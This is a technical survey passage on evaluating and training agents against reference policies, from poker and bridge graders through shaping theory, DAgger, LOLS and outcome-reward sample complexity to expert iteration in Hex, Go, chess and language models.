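The other requirement is knowing the true probability of every chance event the grader corrects for. These probabilities can be calculated for a deck of cards, but a developer testing a web-browsing agent rarely knows how likely a page was to fail to load.

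### Agreement with a solver

DIVAT and AIVAT both estimate how much a player wins. A simpler approach is to count how often an agent chooses the same action as a poker solver, a program that computes a strategy no opponent can exploit. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) collects 11,000 situations in which the solver chooses one action more than half the time. It balances the correct answers among folding, checking, calling and betting, because in an ordinary sample an agent that always folded would score close to 90%.

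They then trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, on solver decisions and had three saved versions play each other. The versions scored 59%, 66% and 78% on the benchmark. In matches of 50,000 hands, the higher-scoring version won each time, by 25 to 51 big blinds per 100 hands. But the best version lost by 22 big blinds per 100 hands to GPT-4, which had scored only 54%.

That match lasted only 1,000 hands. Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand with the same number of chips relative to the bets. This implies a standard error of roughly 41 big blinds per 100 hands for the match, so the defeat may just be bad luck. With AIVAT's standard deviation, the standard error would be about 13 big blinds per 100 hands.

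Zhuang and colleagues give other explanations that would hold even in a long match. GPT-4 often bet into an opponent who had raised before the flop, which the solver rarely does. The trained model had seen very few such bets in its data, and GPT-4 won all 15 hands in which it made one. Playing closer to the solver's strategy also does not guarantee winning. In rock-paper-scissors, the unexploitable strategy plays each option a third of the time. A player who mixes rock and scissors equally is closer to that strategy than one who always plays rock, but loses to that player on average.

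Measuring agreement with a solver is also a problem in poker because very different strategies can be equally good, as Billings and Kan point out. An agent can therefore disagree with the solver without making a mistake. Playing more hands does not correct this, because the score does not include the agent's actual winnings.

### References that see the hidden cards

A privileged reference has information that the agent lacks. Before DIVAT, Billings and Kan used such a grader, EVAT, which compared each action with the best action for someone who could see all the cards. By EVAT's standard, Alfred should have checked and folded on the river, although he had a strong hand and could not have known that Betty's was stronger. EVAT also favored cautious players, because they fold doubtful hands early and so less often reach the river, where its standard is hardest to meet.

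Bridge programs face the same difficulty. They commonly deal the hidden cards at random many times, solve each deal with all four hands face up, and pick the play with the best average result. Averaging makes up for the solver's extra knowledge only for the last decision that depends on the hidden cards.

For example, in a simple card game, a card lies face down and is equally likely to be red or black. The player can stop and take $6, or continue and guess the color, winning $10 if correct and nothing if wrong.

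| | Card is red | Card is black | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Continue, then guess red | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Continue, then guess black | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Continue, as a solver that sees the card values it | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Stopping is better by $1, but the solver grades it as a $4 mistake. The solver values continuing at $10 because it guesses red when the card is red and black when the card is black. The player can't tell these cases apart and has to make the same guess in both. More samples don't help, since the solver values continuing at $10 in every one. *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996) studied this kind of search in bridge. The error is called strategy fusion because the solver combines the best strategies for different deals into one that no player could follow.

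In bridge, a two-way finesse can capture a missing queen whichever opponent holds it, but the right play depends on which opponent has it. A solver with access to every hand always finds that play, while a player who can't see the opponents' cards has to guess and succeeds half the time. Grading against the solver would therefore penalize a player who avoided the guess by taking a line that works 80% of the time.

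In *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games*, Frank and colleagues (1998) measured how much ignoring hidden information hurts performance on a large set of bridge problems. An algorithm that sampled possible deals and solved each as if all the cards were visible got 66% of the problems right, while one designed for hidden cards got more than 95% right. Its results also revealed five errors in the expert book that had supplied the answers.

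Yet programs that use open-card sampling can play very well. According to the magazine Dr. Dobb's, the bridge program GIB competed against 34 of the best players on 12 card-play problems at the 1998 world championship. It led at the halfway point and finished 12th. Its known weakness was that it tended to put off important decisions, as the solver does in the red-and-black game. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling* notes that the method has often produced strong results despite its theoretical faults, and looks for the properties of games that explain this. An open-card solver can therefore play well overall and still grade a decision that avoids a guess unfairly.

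### Learning from a teacher that sees more

The same problem arises when an agent learns by copying a privileged reference. In the red-and-black game, a teacher that sees the card always continues and then names the right color. A student that cannot see the card also learns to continue, but it guesses the color at random because the teacher names red in half the examples and black in the other half. The student earns $5 on average, but would have earned $6 by stopping.

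*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "imitation gap" for the difference between what the teacher does and what the student learns. The paper proves that, in every situation, a student that imitates perfectly learns the average of the teacher's choices over all states that look the same to it.

The paper's main example has several doors. The first door always gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code, which the student can find only by trial and error. One of the other doors gives 2 and the rest give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door that gives 2, so with four doors the student learns to pick one of the last three at random, for an average reward of −0.67. In the experiment, imitation scored −0.59. Training on outcome rewards alone scored 0, because the student did not find the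 code.

As a remedy, Weihs and colleagues train a second copy of the student purely by imitation. Where this copy closely reproduces the teacher's choices, the main student learns mostly from the teacher, and elsewhere it learns mostly from outcome rewards. This method scored 1 on the doors task. In a simulated navigation task it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 77% for imitation and 79% for outcome rewards. When the agent had to find a named object instead, outcome rewards alone did slightly better, at 32% against 30%.

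Another remedy is to take the extra information away gradually. Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) did this in *Suphx* for Mahjong, a four-player game in which a player's view is consistent with more than 10^48 arrangements of the hidden tiles on average. They first trained an agent that saw every tile, then kept training it while blanking out the hidden information at random, because having an ordinary agent copy it did not work well. The chance that each piece remained visible fell from 1 to 0, leaving the agent with only what a normal player sees. They then continued training at a tenth of the learning rate and left out decisions whose probability had changed too much since the agent made them. Without these two precautions, the extra training was unstable and brought no further gains.

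In tests on a million games, the agent trained this way ranked higher than one trained on the same number of games without access to hidden information. The finished program, Suphx, reached a long-run rank of 8.74 on Tenhou, a Mahjong website, compared with 7.46 for top human players in the same room. Suphx used several other new techniques, so its rank does not measure the effect of this one. Li and colleagues also report that copying worked quite well in early experiments when they trained both agents together and limited how much the two could differ. A language model that learns from a copy of itself that has seen the answer is in a similar position, because its teacher has information it lacks.

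### What a fair grade may use

A fair decision grade uses only what the agent could have known. The grader may consider every possible arrangement of the hidden cards, but it has to assume the agent uses the same strategy in all the arrangements the agent can't tell apart. The Bridge World's *Theory of the Play of a Suit at Bridge* does this for a single suit. In its example, the opponents' cards can lie in four ways, with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 15% and 35%. One strategy wins 2, 3, 3 and 4 tricks in these cases, an average of 3.15. The best single strategy averages 3.4, so the grader marks the first one down by a quarter of a trick, however the cards actually lie.

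An estimate of a player's overall skill can make more use of hidden cards, as long as their effects average out. DIVAT chooses each player's baseline action using that player's own cards, but it uses both hands to calculate how much a deviation gained or lost. It scored Betty's call on the turn as a loss of 0.73 bets because Alfred happened to hold a pair of kings. Against a bluff, the same call with the same cards could have scored as a gain. Over thousands of hands, these gains and losses give a sound estimate of who plays better, but the score for this one call doesn't show whether Betty should have folded.

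## What reference scores guarantee in theory

DIVAT's total over thousands of hands was sound, but its grade for a single call could be misleading. Similarly, in reinforcement learning theory, a reference's grades have strong guarantees when summed over a whole game but much weaker ones when an agent acts on each grade alone.

### The performance difference lemma

The central result about sums is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. An agent plays a game, and a grader records the advantage of each move, assuming that the reference plays on from there. On average, these advantages add up to exactly the gap in expected result between the agent and the reference. For a game of T moves, the form that Sun (2021) gives in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* amounts to

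V_agent − V_ref = E[A_ref(s₁, a₁) + A_ref(s₂, a₂) + … + A_ref(s_T, a_T)],

where both values are for the starting state, and E is the average over the states s and actions a that occur when the agent plays.

The dice game with two re-rolls confirms this. Best play is worth $4.67 before the first roll. The cautious player re-rolls a 1, 2 or 3 once and keeps everything else, which is worth $4.25, so the gap is 42 cents. With best play as the reference, this player makes two kinds of mistake. The first roll is a 4 one time in six, and keeping it loses 25 cents, or about 4 cents per game on average. The player re-rolls half the time and then keeps whatever comes up. Keeping a 1, 2 or 3 at that point loses $2.50, $1.50 or $0.50, which averages 75 cents over the six faces, or about 38 cents per game. The two kinds of mistake together lose 42 cents per game, which equals the gap.

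To see why this always works, imagine that the reference takes over from the agent after t moves. If t is zero, the reference plays the whole game, and if t is T, the agent does. Each time t rises by one, the expected result changes by the reference's advantage for the extra move the agent makes. Adding up the T changes gives the whole gap.

The lemma holds for any two policies, so the reference does not have to be the better player. If the agent is stronger, the sum is positive. But the values must be the results the reference would get by playing on, and an engine's scores are only estimates of those results. The states must also come from the agent's own games, because grades collected in the reference's games do not add up to the gap.

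If the advantages come from the agent's own policy instead, the lemma averages them over the states that the better policy would visit. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch, and it explains why agents that learn from outcomes can get stuck. In one example, an agent stands at the left end of a row of 50 states with the goal at the right end, and two of its three actions lead left. If it chooses at random, it needs more than 10^15 steps on average to reach the goal. Until then every outcome is zero and the agent learns nothing, whereas a reference that can already reach the goal can grade the agent's first step.

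### Shaping: grades that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a certain kind of extra reward never changes which policy is best. Take any function Φ (phi) that assigns a number to each state, known as a potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes a reward t steps away count for only γ^t of its size. The reference's value is a natural choice for Φ.

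Consider a three-move game with γ = 1, in which a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The reference estimates the agent's chance of winning as 0.50 at the start, 0.62 after the first move and 0.40 after the second. The agent then wins on the third move.

| Move | Value before | Value after | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1 (win) | +0.60 |
| Sum | | | +0.50 |

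The grades sum to the result minus the starting value, which is 1 minus 0.50. The values in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. If the reference had given 0.90 after the second move, the grades would have been +0.12, +0.28 and +0.10, with the same sum. Every win from this starting position totals +0.50 and every loss −0.50, so the policy that wins most often also has the highest average total, however wrong the reference is about the positions in between.

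This protection depends on using the real result in the last grade. If the grader used the reference's estimate of the final position instead, the total would be that estimate minus 0.50, and the real result would not affect it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a reward for progress towards it and learned to ride in a loop that earned the reward forever. With a potential-based reward, riding away from the goal loses exactly as much reward as riding back gains (for γ = 1), so a loop earns nothing.

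Rewarding the agent with the reference's values, instead of the differences between them, is also unsafe. An agent that received its winning chances as a reward after every move would earn 9 points by holding a position worth 0.9 for ten moves, and only 1 by winning at once. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that any policy's advantages are a valid step reward, because their total differs from the expected result only by a constant (the performance difference lemma). They also constructed a task in which training on a policy's Q-values leads to a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward.

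The cancellation requires each grade to be a difference between state values. Some graders, such as process advantage verifiers, are instead trained to predict each step's advantage directly. Errors in those predictions may not cancel, and in Jia and colleagues' bound the possible loss grows with the number of steps.

### Acting on each grade alone

Keeping the whole sum is safe, but the agent must still wait for the result. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) point out in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* that maximizing the sum can be as hard as the original problem. It is easier to have the agent maximize each grade separately, as if the game ended after every move. Developers who grade a language model token by token often do this by setting the discount factor to zero.

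Grading against the reference gives the best policy if the reference's values are exactly right. Any errors in those values carry over into the policy. Suppose the second move in the table leads to a forced win but the reference undervalues it, while another move keeps the reference's value at 0.62 but wins only half the time. The grades would then favor the move that wins half the time over the one that forces a win.

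| Second move | True winning chance | Grade for this move | Average sum over the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The move played | 100% | −0.22 | +0.50 |
| The alternative | 50% | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of its grades learns the winning move, but one that maximizes each grade alone always chooses the alternative. More games do not help the second agent, because the +0.60 that follows the winning move counts only towards the third move.

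The full sum would also have corrected the open-card solver in the red-and-black game. That solver graded stopping at −4 and continuing at 0. But continuing leads to a guess that loses 10 half the time, so the grades for continuing and then guessing sum to −5 on average. This makes stopping better by $1, which is the correct difference.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential as its initial estimate of the Q-values. If the reference supplies the potential, its errors are therefore equivalent to errors in that initial estimate. They may slow learning, but experience can correct them. An agent that considers only its next grade loses this correction.

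### How much a wrong reference can cost

An agent can also maximize the sum of its next k grades. The same cancellation makes this sum equal the real rewards over those k steps, plus the reference's value for the state k steps ahead, minus the reference's value for the current state. The agent relies on the reference only for what happens after those k steps.

Sun and colleagues calculated how much the agent can lose when the reference's values are wrong by ε (epsilon). With one-step grades, the agent loses on the order of γε/(1 − γ) in some tasks. With k-step sums, it loses at most on the order of γ^k × ε/(1 − γ^k). The table gives the figures for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05. Its last column includes a factor of 2 that appears in both proofs but is left out of the order-of-magnitude formulas.

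| Steps ahead | Loss, ignoring constants | Loss with the factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 | 9.90 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

How serious these losses are depends on the scale of the rewards. If each step can earn up to 1, the discounted total can reach 100, so a loss of 4.95 is about 5% of the maximum. If the only reward is 1 for a win, no policy can lose more than 1, so the one-step figure guarantees nothing, but the 50-step figure still provides a substantial guarantee.

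The example behind the one-step bound shows how a tiny misjudgment adds up. An agent moves along two parallel tracks and can choose either one for each next step. Each step on the lower track carries a penalty of 1, while steps on the upper track carry none. The true future penalty is therefore 0 from the upper track and 1 from the lower, since the agent can always move up again. The reference estimates both at almost exactly 0.5, with a very slightly smaller value for the lower track. An agent that follows one-step grades therefore chooses the lower track every time and accumulates a total penalty of 99 at γ = 0.99, when it could have avoided any penalty.

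Now suppose the agent plans ten steps, carries them out, and then plans again. It sees the real costs inside each plan and consults the reference only about where the plan ends. It is therefore on the lower track at every tenth step, and its cost is about 9.5. With fifty-step plans, the cost is about 1.5.

Longer plans bring back some of the difficulty of learning from outcomes, because more chance events affect each sum. Sun and colleagues tested this trade-off on simulated control tasks, using a reference trained on recordings of an expert policy. On tasks with continuous movements, such as swimming and hopping, the agent learned very little from one-step grading. It performed well only when k was about 20% to 30% of the task's length. On a 200-step task in which the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum, training with sums over 50 or 100 steps clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning.

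### Grading the states the agent reaches

The simplest way to learn from a reference is to copy the moves it makes in its own games, but one error can then lead to many more. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of moves, and an error takes it into situations that the reference never encounters. If every move after the first error is also bad, a 100-move game contains about 37 bad moves on average, compared with one if the agent recovers at once.

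*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent can have a perfect training score and still play as badly as possible. In its example, the reference can reach a perfect result from either of two first moves, but it always plays the left one. The agent practices only the first decision and the position on the left, and it correctly learns that the two first moves are equally good for the reference. It may then go right, into a position it has never practiced, where it has to guess and may get the worst result.

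DAgger, short for data aggregation, is the standard remedy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011.

1. The agent plays, including its own mistakes.
2. The reference names the action it would choose in each state the agent reached.
3. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier ones, retrains the agent on the whole collection, and starts again.

DAgger in its basic form treats all disagreements alike. AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2014, accounts for how much each one worsens the result. It tries an action in a state the agent reached, lets the reference finish the game, and records the result.

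Grading moves by a reference's values works because of the performance difference lemma. If, in the states the agent reaches, its moves lose an average of 0.001 each by the reference's values, then over 100 moves the agent does exactly 0.1 worse than the reference. But Sun and colleagues note that these methods guarantee only a policy as good as the reference, or one that improves on it by a single deviation at each step. If the reference is poor, such a policy may still be far from the best.

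### Who finishes the game

Letting the reference finish every rollout can hide moves that would be much better for the agent, as Chang and colleagues show with a task of two decisions. The agent first chooses *a* or *b*, then *c* or *d*. At the second decision it cannot tell which first choice it made, so it has to choose the same way after both. The reference always chooses *c* second. The losses below are illustrative numbers that fit the argument.

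| First choice | Loss if *c* follows | Loss if *d* follows |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| *b* | 1.1 | 0 |

When the reference finishes the game, *a* leads to a loss of 1.0 and *b* to a loss of 1.1, so the agent learns to choose *a*. After *a*, it learns that *d* is slightly better than *c*. It ends up with a loss of 0.9, a little better than its reference. Changing only its first choice would reduce its loss to zero, but it never learns this from the grades because the reference never follows *b* with *d*.

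Chang and colleagues propose LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), an algorithm that chooses at random whether the reference or the current agent finishes each rollout. If both are equally likely and the agent has learned *d*, the average loss is 0.95 after *a* and 0.55 after *b*, so the agent switches to *b*. Chang and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way either improves substantially on the reference or ends up competitive with it and close to a local optimum, where changing any single decision would help little. However, in the worst case, the number of updates needed to reach a local optimum doubles with every additional decision.

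They tested the combinations on dependency parsing, in which a program links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. The figures give the percentage of words linked correctly. The suboptimal reference acts well only when the right action is obvious, and the bad one picks any legal action.

| Who reaches the state | Who finishes | Optimal reference | Suboptimal reference | Bad reference |
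|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 87.2 | 83.3 | 68.7 |
| Agent | Reference | 90.7 | 87.1 | 75.8 |
| Agent | Either, at random (LOLS) | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.4 |
| Agent | Agent | 86.9 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

Training in the agent's own states helped with every reference. Letting the reference finish, known as reference rollouts, worked best when the reference was optimal. In labeling words as nouns, verbs and so on, reference rollouts scored 95.6%, while the mixed rollouts of LOLS scored 94.1%. When the reference was bad, however, reference rollouts scored almost 14 points lower than LOLS.

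### How many outcomes are enough

A developer without a good reference can train on outcomes alone. Depending on the task, this may take somewhat more data than training on step rewards, or so much more that it is impractical.

Jia and colleagues proved that a method can learn from a fixed record of past games with an amount of data that grows only as a power of the number of steps. The method looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded outcomes, then trains on those rewards. Two wrong step rewards can cancel within a game, but many games pass through the same state with different beginnings and endings, so errors that cancel in one game show up in another. The result requires coverage, which means the record must include, often enough, the states a good policy would reach and the actions it would choose.

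Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how much extra data is needed to learn from outcomes alone. Suppose each of H steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the developer wants a policy within Δ of the best. With good coverage, outcomes alone require on the order of H⁴/Δ² games, while the known lower limit with step rewards is on the order of H³/Δ². The difference is a factor of about H, or about 50 for a task of 50 steps. This factor remains even when each step has only two actions and the states change deterministically, so it comes entirely from merging H rewards into one number.

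These results assume that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that the number of games needed can grow as 2^H for a task of H steps that succeeds only when every step is right. By their formula, getting within 1/8 of the best policy on a task of 20 steps can take more than 260,000 games. Such a task is like a lock with 20 two-way switches that opens only when all are set correctly. Almost every attempt fails, and a failure reveals almost nothing about the code. If each switch showed whether it was right, one attempt would reveal the whole code.

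In many proofs and programs, one wrong step can ruin the result. Emadi says that counting correct steps is a poor substitute for the outcome in such cases. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right makes one error on average, but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. Scoring each step by how much it changes the chance of success avoids this problem, because those changes add up to the outcome itself.

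Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find a similar divide in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent gathers its own data. If a modest collection of states and actions covers everything the agent's possible policies might do, learning from outcomes takes only about H times as many games as learning from step rewards. But they also construct a two-step task, with a reward that depends on d unknown numbers, in which learning from outcomes alone requires a number of games exponential in d, while about d²/Δ² games are enough with step rewards.

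For language models, the dispute is mainly about coverage. A model's state is normally the whole text so far, so two different answers share almost no states after they diverge. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, at the level of tokens, their coverage condition becomes a much stricter requirement to cover whole answers. Emadi argues that long reasoning falls outside their favorable case because the coverage requirement grows exponentially with length. In Emadi's model of blurring, 10,000 outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 47 places from the end if each step preserves 85% of the signal, and up to about 72 places if each preserves 90%. Judging earlier steps requires grades along the way, though not at every step. When all steps blur the signal equally, evenly spaced grades protect best against the worst case.

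All these theorems compare outcomes with true step rewards, which a reference only approximates. If its estimates of the winning chances are wrong by up to 0.05, it can rank two moves in the wrong order when their true chances differ by almost 0.10, and consulting it again gives the same answer. Playing out the moves instead gives an error that keeps shrinking with more games. A gap of 0.10 equals two standard errors after 200 games per move, and a gap of 0.05 does after 800.

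## Search as a reference that improves with the agent

A reference built from the agent's own lookahead search can improve as the agent does, while a fixed reference keeps making the same errors. After the agent learns from the grades, its next search starts from better initial judgments and can produce better grades.

### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call this loop expert iteration. Their agent is a neural network that gives every legal move a probability without looking ahead. Each round has four steps:

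1. The network plays against itself, which supplies a collection of positions.
2. A tree search examines thousands of continuations from each position and finds a better choice of move.
3. The network trains to make the improved choices directly.
4. The search starts again with the new network as its guide.

Without the last step, the reference would stay the same in every round and the method would amount to DAgger.

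Anthony and colleagues tested the loop on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of stones. Their reference, Monte Carlo tree search, ran 10,000 simulated games before each move. In each simulation, it tries the move with the highest value of

r/n + c × √(log N / n) + w × p / (n + 1).

Here n is the number of times the search has tried the move, r is the sum of the results, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, p is the network's probability for the move, and c and w are constants. The formula favors moves that have done well, have had few tries, or have a high probability from the network. With w set to 100, as in the experiments, a move with a probability of 30% starts with a bonus of 30 from the network. The bonus falls to 0.3 after 99 tries and 0.03 after 999, so the simulated results can outweigh a poor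 initial estimate from the network.

A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search without one. The network halved the search's speed, but this matters little, because doubling the unguided search's simulations gave it a win rate of only 56% against its former self. A reviewer for NIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, pointed out a more basic limitation, which is that search needs a model of the environment to predict what each move leads to. The rules of Hex provide one, but many real tasks don't.

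### One move or all the visits

Anthony and colleagues trained one network on only the search's chosen move, the one it tried most often, and another on the share of simulations that went to each move. Suppose 5,000 simulations went to move A, 4,900 to B and 100 to C. The table compares the training penalties for two example networks that both give A a probability of 10%. The penalty for a single move is minus the logarithm of the network's probability for it, and training on the shares averages this penalty over all three moves, weighted by their shares.

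| Network's probabilities for A, B and C | Penalty, chosen move only | Penalty, all visits |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 2.30 | 1.28 |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 2.30 | 2.28 |

The chosen-move target penalizes the two networks equally, even though the search rated B almost as highly as A and soon stopped visiting C. The visit target penalizes a preference for C much more than a preference for B.

After training on 100,000 positions, the two networks mispredicted the search's move at similar rates, 47.0% with the chosen-move target and 47.7% with the visit target. But the network trained on visits was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57% of games between them. As with the poker benchmark, the agreement rate did not reflect the difference in playing strength. Training on three more batches of positions, this time from the network's own play, added another 120 points. Playing without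 any lookahead, the network then won 87 of 162 games against the unguided search it had learned from.

### Results in Hex

Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, which learns from results alone by making the moves of won games more likely and those of lost games less likely. Both methods started from the same network. On average over five training runs, expert iteration improved steadily and produced stronger networks than REINFORCE for the same number of network evaluations. This count leaves out the random moves that finish each simulated game in the search, so the comparison somewhat favors expert iteration.

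Updating the network more often also helped. A version that added 24,300 new moves per round did much better than one that collected 243,000 before each retraining, because the search could use the improved network sooner. Later in training, networks playing without search comfortably beat full searches from earlier rounds.

The finished program, with search, played MoHex 1.0, the latest publicly available version of MoHex. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. The new program won 75.3% of games when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move and could use its endgame solver. Unlike MoHex, which contains hand-written proofs that rule out bad moves, the new program started with only the rules. The newer MoHex 2.0 is about 250 Elo points stronger than MoHex 1.0 on a larger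 board, so the result does not show that expert iteration had produced the best Hex program.

### AlphaGo Zero and the game result

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind (2017) announced the same year, uses an independently developed version of this loop. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network with two outputs. One is a probability p for each move, and the other is a value v between −1 and +1, which estimates the result of the game. The search runs 1,600 simulations per move. It does not finish them with random moves, but relies on v to judge the positions it reaches. Training minimizes

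(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small term that discourages large network weights. Here π(a) is the search's probability for move a, based on its visits, and z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The move probabilities therefore learn from decision grades, and the value learns from an outcome reward.

The rules of Go determine the game's result, z, so training includes a check that is independent of the network and the search. If v were trained only on the search's estimates, which are averages of earlier values, the network and the search could keep reinforcing each other's errors. Suppose v is +0.6 in a type of position that the player wins only 30% of the time. The average result there is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and the squared error is smallest when v equals that average. Training therefore lowers v towards −0.4, later searches avoid the position, and the network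 learns to give the moves that lead to it lower probabilities. The result has the same role in potential-based shaping, where the last grade must use the real result.

Silver and colleagues added two other checks. A new network replaced the best one so far only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. The standard error over 400 games is 2.5 percentage points, so a new network that was only equally strong would rarely pass. The program also resigned hopeless games to save time, but it played 10% of games to the end to check that it could have won fewer than 5% of those it would have resigned. Anthony and colleagues skipped the matches between networks, which would have taken too much compute, and found no need for them.

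All of these checks use games that the program plays against itself, so they can miss a weakness that it never exploits. They were still enough to produce superhuman play. After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone, so even at the end of training, search found a great deal that the network had not learned.

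Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human experts' moves. It predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

### When search improves the policy

The loop can make progress only if the search chooses better moves than the network. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) shows that it may not, even if it correctly evaluates every move it tries. In the paper's example, three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Choosing moves with these probabilities earns 0.2 on average. A search that has time for only two moves and tries the most probable ones never tries the good move, so it earns 0, and a network that learns from it gets worse.

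Short searches are prone to this problem because a full-size Go board has up to 362 possible moves. AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess, adds random noise to the network's probabilities so that the search can try any move. Danihelka and colleagues point out that this noise can make an already perfect policy worse. Training on visit counts also doesn't guarantee a better policy when there are few simulations.

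They propose a different way to choose moves:

1. Add a random number to the logarithm of each move's probability. The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the move with the highest total an exact random draw from the network's policy.
2. Evaluate the n moves with the highest totals.
3. Give each of these moves a bonus that rises with its value, and choose the move with the highest new total.

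The search always evaluates the move the policy would have drawn. The bonus can replace that move only with one of equal or higher value, so the expected result cannot fall. In the three-move example with two evaluations, the best move is among the two about 49% of the time, so a large enough bonus raises the expected result from 0.20 to about 0.49.

Danihelka and colleagues tested this change in MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that learns the rules from play. On a 9×9 Go board, the original program failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the modified version learned reliably with two. On the full board with 400 simulations per move, the modified version did at least as well as the original.

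The proof assumes correct values, but in practice they come from a network that is still learning. If the values are wrong, a search can replace a good move with a bad one. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by giving less weight to uncertain values. It multiplies each estimated advantage by τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error and τ is the typical size of a true advantage.

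For example, when τ is 0.2, a move with an estimated advantage of 0.30 and an error of 0.30 has an adjusted advantage of 0.09, while a move with an estimate of 0.20 and an error of 0.10 has an adjusted advantage of 0.16. The second move now ranks first because its estimate is more certain. Oren and colleagues report better overall performance with this method in tests that included 9×9 Go and chess. The method assumes that the errors average zero, so it does not correct for a network that consistently overrates the same kind of position.

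### A network trained on a fixed reference

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained chess networks on a fixed reference. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which at 50 milliseconds each would have taken a single processor about 24 years. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. It plays the move with the highest predicted winning chances, without searching.

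The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. The table shows its results in a tournament among programs. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned chess from self-play, as AlphaZero did.

| Player | Uses search | Elo in the tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish at 50 ms per move, its reference | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
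| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The network is rated 412 points below its reference and should score about 9% against it. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether a larger network would close the gap, and they consider it unlikely that one trained this way would greatly surpass Stockfish. They see this as a safety advantage because the method is unlikely to produce strong, unexpected abilities. Without search, Leela's value network did better than theirs, but it also receives the history of the game and has a different design, so the comparison is weak evidence about the training method alone.

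The way Ruoss and colleagues prepared the grades also caused a fault in the network. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, and they converted all of these to a 100% chance of winning. Checkmate in three and checkmate in five then get the same grade, so the network sometimes switches between winning plans without finishing the game, and may end up with a draw. In clearly won positions, they worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top moves.

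The form of the grade made a large difference in smaller networks. One trained on the value of every move solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 65.7% for one trained only on Stockfish's best moves. This was mostly because grading every move gives about 30 times as many training examples from the same positions.

### Language models that teach themselves

The same loop can train language models. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes it in terms of expert iteration, with the visit counts of a tree search as the training target. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), developers use tree search both to improve answers at inference time and to train models on the search results.

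So far the gains from training have often been modest. The developers of DeepSeek-R1 had difficulty improving their model repeatedly through its own tree search. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that such methods can do little better than GRPO, which uses no tree and instead samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The paper attributes part of the problem to the visit counts. In Hex, each visit belongs to a definite move, but in text two branches may express the same idea in different words, and a search that counts them separately wastes effort exploring the idea twice.

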